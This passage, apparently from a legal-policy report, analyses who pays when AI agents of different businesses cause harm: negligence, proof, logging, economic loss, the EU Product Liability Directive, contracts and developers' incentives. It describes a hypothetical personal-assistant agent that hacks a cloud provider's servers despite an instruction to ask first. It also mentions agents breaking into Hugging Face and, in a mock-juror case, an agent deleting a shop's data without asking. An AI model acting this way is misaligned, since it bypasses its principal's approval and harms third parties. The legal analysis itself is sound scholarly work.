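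Treating agents as employees would affect both sides of a claim between operators. If the wholesaler is liable for its agent's failure to return the cooling, the ice-cream maker should be responsible for its own agent's decision to lend it. The florist has no agent, so her claim could not be reduced because of an agent's mistakes.

Combining shares of fault could change who pays when several defendants are liable. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares. The total of 64 per cent took the employer past the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability, so the victim could collect the full award from the employer.

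The employee comparison looks like the most workable of these approaches for claims between operators, because it relies on what the agents did rather than on how a developer trained them. But a court would still need a standard of conduct, and agents have no equivalent of ships' navigation rules.

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a related question about trading software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a technical failure at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that B2C2 had known of the mistake. The majority upheld the trades based on what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program. The minority asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have recognised an obvious error. The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is hard to apply to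 an AI agent whose programmer never considered the action it took. The minority's test is closer to judging an agent like an employee.

### Proving that carelessness caused the loss

A careless operator owes nothing if the loss would have happened anyway. American courts ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Herbosch reports that some other legal systems require a probability close to 90 per cent.

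If a precaution would have reduced the chance of an accident from p<sub>0</sub> to p<sub>1</sub>, the probability that it would have prevented an accident that did happen is

(p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) / p<sub>0</sub>.

This assumes that the precaution never causes accidents itself. The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which the wholesaler could test its agent's commands for $4,000 a year. The ice-cream maker has an alarm, and the florist has no useful precaution. Each victim has lost $100,000 after the wholesaler skipped its tests.

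| Victim | Yearly chance of loss without tests | Yearly chance of loss with tests | Probability that tests would have prevented the loss | Award if cause must be more likely than not | Award in proportion to that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-cream maker | 11% | 5% | 55% | $100,000 | About $55,000 |
| Florist | 15% | 10% | 33% | $0 | About $33,000 |

Under the usual standard, the ice-cream maker recovers its full loss and the florist recovers nothing, even though the wholesaler was equally careless towards both. If the florist were the only possible victim, the wholesaler would have no reason to run the tests. With a proportional award, it would expect to pay her $5,000 a year if it skipped the tests, so it would spend the $4,000 to run them.

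Some courts already compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery when a doctor's mistake may have harmed them. Herbosch would extend this approach to AI, or shift the burden of proof to the defendant, as the European Union once proposed.

### Logs from both sides and reliable identities

Probabilities like these don't show which of two agents failed. In the borrowed-cooling case, the wholesaler's log might record a message at one o'clock returning the cooling, while the ice-cream maker's log records none. A court that saw only one log might easily blame the wrong firm. If it also had the other log and the control panel's record, it could establish whether the message left one system, reached the other and had any effect.

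When one agent hands work to another, the exchange often leaves no log, and the operator may not know which other agents worked on its task. Srinivasan, writing as a law student, would require a record of each handoff. The record would identify the agent that acted and its developer, and include the instructions the agent received and its output.

Logs may also include a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. IMDA's group warned that this text may not accurately show why the agent acted. Even so, if the wholesaler's agent had written that the cooling was due back at one o'clock, a court would at least know that the deadline was among the information the agent was using.

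Even a complete log is of little use if the names in it are unreliable, because an outsider could pose as the wholesaler's agent. Srinivasan would give every agent a verifiable identity that can be traced to its developer. An injured operator also needs to know which operator was using the agent, since thousands of firms may use the same developer's product. The US standards agency NIST announced work on agent identity in February 2026, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry has published a standard format for recording what agents do. Srinivasan complains that the law doesn't yet require companies to use such tools.

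### Who should bear an unexplained loss

A negligence claim fails if nobody can establish what happened, so a defendant can gain from keeping poor records, as in the law of ship collisions. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that borrowed cooling will cost the ice-cream maker $100,000, and that full logs would show the wholesaler to be at fault in half of those cases. The wholesaler would expect to pay $2,500 a year with full logs and nothing without them.

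*Acting with AI* would let a court hold missing or self-serving logs against whoever controlled the logging. If the court presumed the wholesaler was at fault whenever its logs were missing, the wholesaler would expect to pay $5,000 a year without logs and $2,500 with them. When the developer controls what an agent records, as is often the case, the presumption should fall on the developer unless the operator switched the logging off.

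American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof in this way. Abungu cites *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. The court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury. That reasoning would help a florist whose flowers died after two operators were both careless, but it helps the ice-cream maker less, because its own agent may have caused the loss.

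If neither operator kept logs, dividing the loss equally seems fairer than leaving it with the firm that suffered it. If both kept good logs and the cause is still unclear, there is a stronger case for leaving the loss where it fell, since neither firm has made the other's claim harder to prove. A harmed bystander should not be left with the loss in that case, because she had no part in the agents' dealings and no logs to keep.

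### IMDA's hypothetical case

A claim can also fail even when everybody knows what the agent did. In IMDA's hypothetical case, Company Y supplies a personal-assistant agent to Alice. She tells it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action, and to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document stored by a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get them. This prolongs the outage and makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money through identity theft.

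In its written reasoning, the agent describes the hack as a high-impact action that would normally require Alice's approval, and adds that she is asleep and the class may soon be full. Alice is the operator, while Y and the company that built the underlying model are both developers. Z runs no agent, so it is in a similar position to the online shop discussed earlier.

Under negligence, Z must first show that it was owed a duty of care. IMDA's group generally agreed that damage to Z was foreseeable, but Z might not have a close enough relationship with Y. Z would then have to prove that somebody took too little care.

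| Party | What might have prevented the hack | Obstacle to proving fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosing its weaknesses | It knew little about how others would use the model |
| Maker of the agent's browser tool | Blocking dangerous actions or websites | The tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | Testing the agent, adding approval steps and disclosing the remaining risks | It had warned users that the agent might act unexpectedly |
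| Alice | Giving clear instructions and watching the agent | She had told it to ask first, and constant monitoring would be a heavy burden |

Weak security on Z's part could reduce its award and make it liable to the people whose documents leaked. The group assumed that Z had met industry standards, and wondered whether businesses like Z would eventually have to defend themselves specifically against agents, for example with tests that only humans can pass.

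The agent's reasoning, if the court trusts it, suggests that clearer instructions from Alice would have made no difference. Another obstacle to proving causation is that hacking a server may seem too remote from booking a class. This argument has weakened since the paper appeared in May 2026, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months later. The group concluded that everyone might have taken reasonable care, which would leave Z and the owners of the documents to bear their own losses.

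Under strict liability, the law could let victims claim against any member of a defined group, such as the model developer and Y. The members would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. The law could also require one company, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the harm, to pay the victims first, and let it recover contributions from the others.

IMDA's group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, disagreed about whether strict liability was suitable. Supporters said it would spare victims a long technical dispute. Opponents feared unlimited claims and objected that it would treat careful companies the same as careless ones. The second objection is overstated, since a careful company should cause fewer accidents and so pay less. The fear of unlimited claims is more serious, because one hack can expose thousands of documents. The group discussed capping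 liability, limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, and covering only victims one or two steps removed from the agent. A one-step limit might protect Z but exclude the people whose documents Z stored.

### Why California's AB 316 does not say who pays

California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, stops defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from blaming its autonomy. In the hypothetical case, neither Y nor Alice could escape liability merely by saying that the agent had decided to hack Z by itself. They could still argue that they had taken reasonable care or that someone else was responsible.

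AB 316 is less helpful when several companies' agents work together. Suppose the wholesaler's main agent passes the cooling job to a second company's scheduling agent, which uses a third company's agent to operate the control panel. Nobody chose this combination in advance. The law prevents all three developers from blaming the AI's autonomy, but each can still blame another developer's agent. Srinivasan points out that older rules on defective components don't fit well either, because they assume a manufacturer selected the parts before selling the product.

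Srinivasan suggests that legislators could adopt joint and several liability, divide the loss in proportion to fault, or presume that the main agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would give the ice-cream maker an obvious defendant, which could decide which other agents its product may call. But it would be harsh on a small developer whose product relies on much larger companies' agents, unless the developer could recover the cost from those companies.

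According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems, but only in discrimination cases. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement on AI harms is not binding in England, so courts there still have to settle how operators and developers share a loss caused by several agents.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

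In the United States, juries often decide what share of the fault each party bears. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 American adults with university degrees through Prolific, an online research platform. The participants first learned to recognise legal fault by asking whether someone had been careless, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable.

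Each participant judged two of four invented cases, each involving a $100,000 loss. In one, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney disease followed a friend's fasting advice alongside an AI diet plan. In the other two, an AI system revealed an unpublished novel and another AI system deleted a shop's data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI (the operator, in this report's terms), the company behind it (the developer) and, at first, the AI system itself.

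The data-loss case is the closest to a claim between two operators. An electronics shop and a restaurant share a server. The shop's owner manages it and ignores two emails recommending backups. The restaurant's owner asks an AI agent to speed up his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds the shop's data. The agent finds the server full and, without asking, deletes old files, most of which belong to the shop.

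The participants divided the fault again after learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. They then learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed the result.

In the first round, 36 per cent of participants put some fault on the AI system in at least one of their cases. Participants did so in 40 per cent of answers about the novel, 37 per cent of those about the data loss, 16 per cent about the kidnapping and 10 per cent about the diet.

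Participants moved the AI system's share in different ways in the second round. Three people began with identical answers about the novel:

| Answer | Victim | Developer | Operator | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another participant, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third participant, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

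The top participant in the second round assigned the AI system's whole share of the fault to the developer. The next increased everyone's share in proportion. The last put more fault on the victim and the operator and less on the developer. If the law reduced the award by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 under the first answer and $75,000 under the last.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73 per cent), the victim or operator took on some of the system's share of the fault. That share went to the victim alone in 23 answers, to the operator alone in 31 and to both in 17. This measure assumes that the developer should absorb all the fault. Many participants had scaled up the remaining shares, and after allowing for that, the victim or operator gained extra fault in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). The lower figure is better evidence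 that people actively shift blame away from developers, but it may still include some people who would have changed their minds anyway, because every participant received the same information between the first two rounds.

The third round tested whether people adjust their findings to avoid a legal cut-off. Some American states deny a victim any compensation if it bears at least half the fault, and a few do so if it bears any fault. Other cut-offs determine when one defendant may have to pay another's share. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to learn rules without cut-offs and the rest to learn one rule with a cut-off.

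| Cut-off | Estimated increase in answers on the victim's side of the cut-off | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim recovers nothing if at all at fault | 2.2 percentage points | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| Victim recovers nothing if at least 50% at fault | 4.7 points | −3.0 to 12.5 |
| Developer may have to pay the full award if at all at fault | 0.6 points | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| Developer may have to pay the full award if at least 51% at fault | 6.8 points | −1.3 to 14.9 |

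None of these effects was statistically significant by itself. Together, the cut-offs increased the share of answers on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of the 258 answers given under a cut-off rule had switched sides since the second round, nine of them to the victim's side.

One participant in the data-loss case reduced the shop owner's fault from 50 to 49 per cent and gave almost the same explanation as before. This raised the owner's award from nothing to $51,000. Another participant raised the owner's fault from 33 to 50 per cent, which left the owner with nothing. Participants who moved their figure across a threshold and explained why usually offered a new argument about the facts, and none mentioned the money.

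The study doesn't rule out a larger effect in real trials. The intervals are wide, and many participants had no reason to adjust their answers because those answers already allowed the victim to recover. They also decided alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers' arguments and deliberate together. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research on real verdicts, in which Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where this would bar recovery. Differences between the states or their cases could explain that result.

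Cut-offs are especially dangerous for operators, because a jury can usually criticise a business's own precautions. In the data-loss case, participants assigned the shop owner an average of 41 per cent of the fault in the second round. Under a 50 per cent bar, he would recover nothing if a jury assigned him nine more percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Under this rule, if blame shifts from the AI system to an operator who can't pay, the victim could collect from a careless developer instead. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would not help when blame shifts to the victim. A judge could address that problem directly by telling jurors from the start which party the agent's actions are legally attributed to.

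## Financial losses between businesses and the contracts that allocate them

An operator that can prove fault and cause may still recover nothing because of the kind of loss it suffered. When one operator's agent harms another's business, the business often loses money, data or customers without any injury to a person or damage to property. Financial loss of this kind is called pure economic loss, and courts in many countries usually refuse to make a careless defendant pay for it. Operators can agree on a different rule by contract, but only if they deal with each other before the harm occurs.

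### The economic-loss rule

In 1969, contractors digging up a road in Birmingham damaged a cable and cut off the power to a metal factory for fourteen and a half hours. The metal in the furnace lost £368 in value, and the factory lost £400 of profit on it. The factory also lost £1,767 of profit on four more batches it would have melted during the outage. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), the English Court of Appeal awarded the £368 and the £400 but refused the £1,767, because that loss did not follow from damage to any of the factory's property.

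A claim by the ice-cream maker would divide in the same way. If the wholesaler's agent carelessly switched off the ice-cream maker's cooling for a day, the maker could recover the value of the melted stock and the profit on it, but not the profit on ice cream it could not make that day.

American courts apply a similar rule. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and a firm that had hired the ship could not use it for two weeks. The Supreme Court rejected the firm's claim because the propeller belonged to someone else.

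American lawyers also use the name "economic-loss rule" for a rule about buyers. If a product fails without harming anything else, the buyer can usually recover its loss only under its contract, as the Supreme Court held in 1986 in a case about supertanker turbines. A wholesaler whose own agent overpays for fish would therefore have to seek recovery under its contract with the developer.

Not every country has such a rule. Germany's main provision on negligence protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not wealth as such. French law has no general bar on claims for pure economic loss, and courts limit them mainly by requiring that the loss be certain and direct.

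### Why courts refuse these claims

One reason is that a single mistake can cost many people money. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In 1980, two ships collided in a Louisiana channel and spilled a toxic chemical. The authorities closed the channel and nearby fishing grounds, and 41 lawsuits followed. The courts rejected claims from shipping companies, marinas, seafood sellers and tackle shops whose own property was undamaged. An agent that disabled a large cloud service could affect far more businesses.

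Another reason is that one firm's loss may be another's gain, an argument that the legal economist William Bishop developed in 1982. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has a 10 per cent chance each year of stopping the ice-cream maker's online sales for a day. The ice-cream maker would lose $8,000 of profit, but its customers would go to a rival, which would earn $6,000 more. Society's net loss would be $2,000, or an average of $200 a year. If the wholesaler were liable for the full $8,000, it would expect to pay $800 a year, so it would spend $500 a year to remove a risk that costs society only $200. This argument assumes that the rival has spare ice cream to sell. If it had none, the lost sales would be at least partly a real loss to society.

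Courts also observe that businesses can protect themselves by contract. A firm that depends on an online service can buy a guarantee or insurance, and it knows better than an outsider what an hour without the service would cost.

These reasons fit some dealings between agents better than others. When one agent misleads another in a private exchange, there is a single victim and the loss is usually easy to measure, so the fear of endless claims is a poor reason to refuse compensation. The argument that businesses can allocate losses by contract is strong for two tenants of one building but weak for two agents that met online a second before the accident.

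### The main exceptions

The rule covers carelessness, but someone who deliberately lies to a business or sabotages it can owe compensation for purely financial harm. With an AI agent, a court has to decide whose intention matters, as the judges in *Quoine* did with trading software. A fraud claim is difficult if the wholesaler's agent invents a false statement that nobody at the wholesaler knew about.

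A careless statement can also create liability if the speaker took responsibility for it and the listener reasonably relied on it. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank about a client's finances and lost money after the bank gave a favourable reference. The House of Lords accepted that a bank could be liable for such a reference. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had said the reference was "without responsibility". An operator could have its agent attach a similar disclaimer to every message.

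A few courts compensate a business if the defendant could have foreseen harm to that business in particular. An accident in a railway freight yard forced the airline People Express out of its terminal at Newark airport for twelve hours, and in 1985 New Jersey's Supreme Court let the airline sue for its losses from cancelled flights. Most American states have not adopted this rule. Some courts also make an exception for people who earn their living from a shared resource. In the Louisiana case, the trial court let commercial fishermen continue with their claims.

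Legislatures can create exceptions too. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of unauthorised access sue for the cost of investigating an intrusion, restoring data and losing service. Hugging Face probably suffered these losses. But the Act requires intentional or knowing conduct, and OpenAI could argue that it never meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The Act also bars claims for negligent design of software.

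### Four losses compared

Suppose the wholesaler carelessly lets its agent do four kinds of damage.

| What the agent does | Loss | What the victim could probably recover for negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the ice-cream maker's customer database | $10,000 to restore it and $15,000 in lost orders | All $25,000 if the court treats the data as property, otherwise little or nothing |
| Wrongly tells the ice-cream maker's agent that the power is about to fail, so it sells $40,000 of stock for $25,000 | $15,000 | Usually nothing, unless the wholesaler took responsibility for the information |
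| Floods a payment service with requests, so the ice-cream maker can't take orders for a day | $8,000 | Usually nothing |
| Closes an automatic door on the florist and breaks her arm | $12,000 in medical bills and $8,000 in lost earnings | All $20,000 |

The florist recovers her lost earnings because they result from an injury. The ice-cream maker's lost orders after the outage are also a real loss, but they don't result from damage to anything it owns. It might have a contract claim against the payment service.

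The database is the hardest of the four because courts disagree about whether data is property. In 2000, an American court found that a computer system suffered "physical damage" when it lost its programming in a power cut. In 2003, another American court held that data was not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles the question for negligence.

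If a court treats the $40,000 that each tenant lost in the calendar clash as pure economic loss, neither tenant can recover it, even from a careless neighbour. A negligence rule would then no longer give the wholesaler enough reason to buy the $3,000 check on its agent's updates.

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will suit every use of AI and every type of harm. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the setting. The four losses above support them on the type of harm, which can decide the case even when the same operator is careless in the same way.

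### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union is extending strict liability to software, but this will do little for businesses. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The victim must show that the product lacked the safety people could rightly expect. Courts must consider whether the product keeps learning after its release and how other products likely to connect with it could foreseeably affect it. An agent might therefore be defective because it copes badly with other agents.

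Under the Directive, only a natural person (a human being, not a company) has a right to compensation. An insurer that has paid such a person can take over the claim. The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything the owner uses only for work.

The rule for data is narrower, because any professional use of the data rules out a claim. A freelancer who uses her laptop for both work and family photographs can claim if an agent destroys the laptop, but not if it deletes a file she uses for both work and personal purposes. The European Parliament and Council say this difference is meant to avoid too many lawsuits. An owner who can restore a file from a backup at no cost may have no loss to claim for.

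Pure economic loss alone does not trigger liability under the Directive. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

In the table above, the florist could claim against the developer for her broken arm and lost earnings if a defect in the agent closed the door. She would get nothing for the dead flowers, because she keeps them only for her business, and the ice-cream maker could claim nothing at all. The Directive therefore separates private life from business, unlike space law or the law of the road, and it doesn't matter whether the victim runs an agent. A man who uses a phone assistant could claim if it wiped his photographs, but not if it tricked him into placing ten grocery orders.

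An operator that only uses someone else's agent is not a manufacturer. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a business that uses software only internally doesn't become one either. That is right for software the business has bought, but doubtful for an agent it builds itself, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". The Directive applies to such a product from its first commercial use in the Union.

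The Directive does not affect other claims under national law, so the ice-cream maker could still sue for negligence or breach of contract. A country might also extend strict liability to damage to business property. In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice held that the previous directive, from 1985, did not prevent France from doing so, but it is uncertain whether that reasoning applies to the new Directive.

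A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in ordinary claims, including claims by companies, but the EU withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's centrist allies were divided in October 2026 over bringing such rules back.

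### How far countries have adopted the Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service on or after that date. The original text covered only products from the following day, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to include 9 December itself. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless someone modifies them so substantially that they count as new.

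Many countries will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that German courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation. In Austria, consultation on a ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

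A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law implements it. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim may have to rely on the older law, which judges should interpret in line with the new Directive as far as they can. The victim may also have a claim against the state.

Even the national laws that exist will differ a little. The Directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter a lot for AI agents. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that could make it easier for victims to rely on a presumption that a complex product was defective.

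### Terms, indemnities and caps

Tort law does not compensate most financial losses, so operators that want compensation have to arrange it in advance. The wholesaler could give the ice-cream maker an indemnity, a promise to cover specified losses, such as those from missed deliveries. The two firms could cap the indemnity at $50,000 a year and require each other to keep logs.

Contracts can also take protection away. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. Software suppliers commonly exclude liability for lost profits and cap their liability at a year's fees. Under such a cap, an ice-cream maker that pays $1,200 a year for a booking service might recover only $1,200 of a $40,000 loss.

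The law limits what such terms can do. English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, and judges can reject many other standard exclusions as unreasonable. Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. Companies may still decide among themselves who bears the final cost. For example, a large manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree never to seek repayment from that firm.

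Operators can accept liability to one another by agreeing to the same platform's terms. Twenty firms would need 190 separate contracts to cover every pair, but only 20 if each contracted with the platform. A yacht race in 1894 shows that this can work between parties who never negotiate with each other. Each owner promised the organising club to follow its racing rules, one of which made a yacht that broke them liable for "all damages". The *Satanita* broke a rule and sank the *Valkyrie*. The *Satanita*'s owner relied on a statute that capped his liability at £8 per ton. The House of Lords held in 1896 that the entrants had made a contract with one another by accepting the rules, so he had to pay in full. A platform's terms could similarly make each operator liable to the others for losses they could not recover in tort, but anyone outside the agreement would have only the ordinary law.

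Platforms also decide which agents may enter and may use that power for their own benefit. *Delegation Rights* models a user, an agent's provider and a platform that invest before they know exactly what will go wrong. If the platform can shut out any agent, the user and the provider invest too little, because they could lose access after paying to adapt to the platform. If users can bring in any agent, the provider spends too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and on outsiders.

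The paper proposes certification as a compromise. An agent that proves its user's authorisation, keeps records that others can audit, and meets security and request limits would have a protected right of entry. The platform could exclude other agents. The paper's simulations favour this arrangement, but they use illustrative numbers instead of data from a real platform. The result also depends on a certifier that can recognise a dangerous agent.

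### When the default rule matters

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the cheapest solution whichever of them the law makes liable. Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends so many requests to the building's calendar that the ice-cream maker expects to lose $10,000 a year in real, unrecovered sales. Either the wholesaler can prevent this by limiting the requests, which costs $4,000 a year, or the ice-cream maker can buy a separate booking system for $7,000.

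If the wholesaler is liable for lost sales, it pays the $4,000 to limit its agent's requests. If it is not liable, the ice-cream maker can offer it $5,500 to limit them. The wholesaler then makes $1,500, and the ice-cream maker spends $1,500 less than it would on its own system. The wholesaler limits its agent either way, so the law affects only who pays.

The bargain saves the two firms $3,000. If negotiating it and checking that the wholesaler complies would cost more than that, the firms won't agree to it, and the ice-cream maker will buy the more expensive system.

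| Legal default | Cost of bargaining | Precaution | Wholesaler's cost | Ice-cream maker's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler liable | Any | Limit on requests | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| No liability | None | Limit on requests | −$1,500 | $5,500 | $4,000 |
| No liability | More than $3,000 | Separate system | $0 | $7,000 | $7,000 |

Making the wholesaler liable isn't always better. If the separate system cost only $2,000, the ice-cream maker should buy it, and would do so if the wholesaler weren't liable. If the wholesaler were liable and the two made no bargain, the wholesaler would spend $4,000 instead. When bargaining is expensive, lawmakers should therefore put the loss on whoever can usually prevent it more cheaply.

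Bargaining becomes harder as the number of victims grows. Suppose the same requests cost 20 firms $500 a year each, and none of them can protect itself. The limit would still cost $4,000 and prevent $10,000 of losses, a net saving of $6,000. But if each firm needed its own contract, at $350 each, arranging all 20 would cost $7,000, more than the saving. Each firm would also be tempted to let the others pay for the limit. One clause in every tenant's lease could solve the problem far more cheaply.

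Even when firms can bargain easily, the result may be unfair. If the wholesaler isn't liable, the ice-cream maker has to pay it to stop the harm, whereas a supporter of corrective justice would say the wholesaler should compensate the ice-cream maker. Paying operators to stop could also encourage them to run disruptive agents. Two firms can't bargain sensibly about an agent's mistakes if neither knows how often it makes them.

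### Standing contracts between agents

Some lawyers and engineers want to make agreements cheap enough for agents that interact only briefly. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry would link each agent to a legally responsible person or company. Machine-readable contracts attached to the agent would set out what it may do, and software would check the agent's actions against them as it works. The contracts could also incorporate the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment.

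Existing technical standards let agents exchange messages and prove that they have permission to use a system, but Blycha and colleagues point out that they don't establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Blycha and colleagues also argue that strict liability would discourage businesses from using agents if operators had no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

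Under such a system, the wholesaler's and the ice-cream maker's agents could exchange a capped indemnity before their first booking. Bargaining would then take almost no time or money, provided their operators had already chosen sensible terms. The indemnity would not cover harms that nobody thought to include.

Blycha and colleagues list "participants outside the framework" and "residual common law liability" among the limits of AULA. The florist is outside the framework because she has no agent to register. If the wholesaler and the ice-cream maker waived all claims against each other, she would keep her own claim, but they would have one less reason to take precautions that also protect her.

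The operators could promise each other to compensate outsiders such as the florist, and in many legal systems she could enforce a promise clearly made for her benefit. But they have little reason to make such a promise voluntarily. A government could require it from every operator that wants to register an agent, though the florist's protection would then come from regulation rather than a bargain.

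## How liability changes what developers spend on safety

Operators choose an agent's job and permissions, but its developer largely determines how it behaves when something unexpected happens. A rule that makes operators pay for accidents will therefore lead to better agents only if some of the cost reaches developers.

### How a judgment reaches the developer

Suppose the wholesaler's agent causes $100,000 of the ice-cream maker's stock to melt. The ice-cream maker might sue the developer directly, or it might sue the wholesaler, which could then seek repayment from the developer under their contract. Even if the wholesaler pays the whole judgment itself, it may switch to another developer unless this one cuts the price or improves the agent.

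These routes put very different amounts of pressure on the developer. Suppose the developer has 500 customers like the wholesaler, and research costing $600,000 a year would cut each customer's yearly chance of a $100,000 accident by two percentage points. The research would prevent $1 million of losses a year, so the developer should do the research.

| Route | What the research saves or earns the developer each year | Is that enough to pay for it? |
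|---|---|---|
| Victims collect their full losses from the developer | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| Operators pay victims and recover up to $1,200 per accident from the developer | $12,000 | No |
| Operators bear the judgments and pay more for a safer agent | Up to $1,000,000 | Only if customers recognise and pay for at least 60 per cent of the improvement |

The second and third routes can operate together, but when a contract caps liability at a low amount, the developer's incentive to spend on safety depends mostly on customers' judgment. Customers may not be able to tell which agent is safer until something goes wrong.

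How much a developer spends on safety also depends on how many customers it has. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, treat safety research as a durable precaution, because a developer that has found a safer algorithm can keep using it without paying for the discovery again. A competitor with 50 customers would have to spend the same $600,000 but would prevent only $100,000 of losses.

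### Shavell's case of a liable manufacturer

In Shavell's model of self-driving cars, users A and B each lose $25,000 in a collision. If manufacturers are strictly liable for harm to the other car, A's manufacturer pays B and B's manufacturer pays A. Competition leaves manufacturers no spare profit, so A's manufacturer recovers its payments by charging A a fee for each mile. A travels 10,000 miles a year, which in the $30,000 car leads to an average of 0.15 collisions, so the fees total $3,750 a year.

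The safer $31,000 car would reduce the fee to $3,125. A would spend $1,000 more on the car and save only $625 in fees, so A buys the cheaper one, although the safer car would save society $1,250. A's own losses don't affect the decision, because B's manufacturer pays for them.

Strict liability doesn't make the cars any safer here because it replaces one reason for buyers to want a safe car with another. With no liability, buyers want a safe car to reduce their own losses. Under strict liability, they no longer worry about those losses, but they want a safe car to get a lower fee. The two reasons are equally strong because both users lose the same amount in a collision.

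The charge should also depend on how much the car is used. If the manufacturer added a fixed sum to the car's price, A would make another 1,000 miles of trips for a benefit of $100, even though they would cost the manufacturer $375. A fee per mile prevents this. Many AI developers already charge by usage, but usually based on the amount of computing rather than the risk of harm. The wholesaler may pay as much for an hour of writing newsletters as for an hour of controlling the building's cooling, but a fee that passed on liability accurately would be much higher for controlling the cooling.

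Holding manufacturers liable only for negligence works better for safety. Suppose courts treat the safer $31,000 car as the minimum that a careful manufacturer would sell. With the cheaper car, A would pay $3,750 in fees and bear $3,750 of A's own losses, a total of $7,500. With the safer car, A would pay the extra $1,000, owe no fee and bear $3,125 of losses, a total of $4,125, so A buys it. But as before, A still travels too much under a negligence rule.

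This works only if a careless manufacturer has to compensate the other driver. If it had to compensate only its own customer, A would pay for that compensation through the fee and later get it back. The cheaper car would cost A $33,750 in total and the safer one $34,125, so A would choose the cheaper one. An AI developer's promise to compensate only its own customers could have the same weakness.

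### When one developer supplies both agents

The wholesaler and the ice-cream maker may well use agents from the same developer. In the car example, a developer that supplied both sides would have to pay for both losses under strict liability, so a collision would cost it $50,000. Making A's car safer would save the developer $625 in payments to B and $625 in payments to A. The total of $1,250 exceeds the $1,000 cost of the improvement, so the developer would make it.

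A large market share has some of the same effect. If the developer supplies a fraction s of the cars that A meets, the safer car saves it an average of

$625 × (1 + s).

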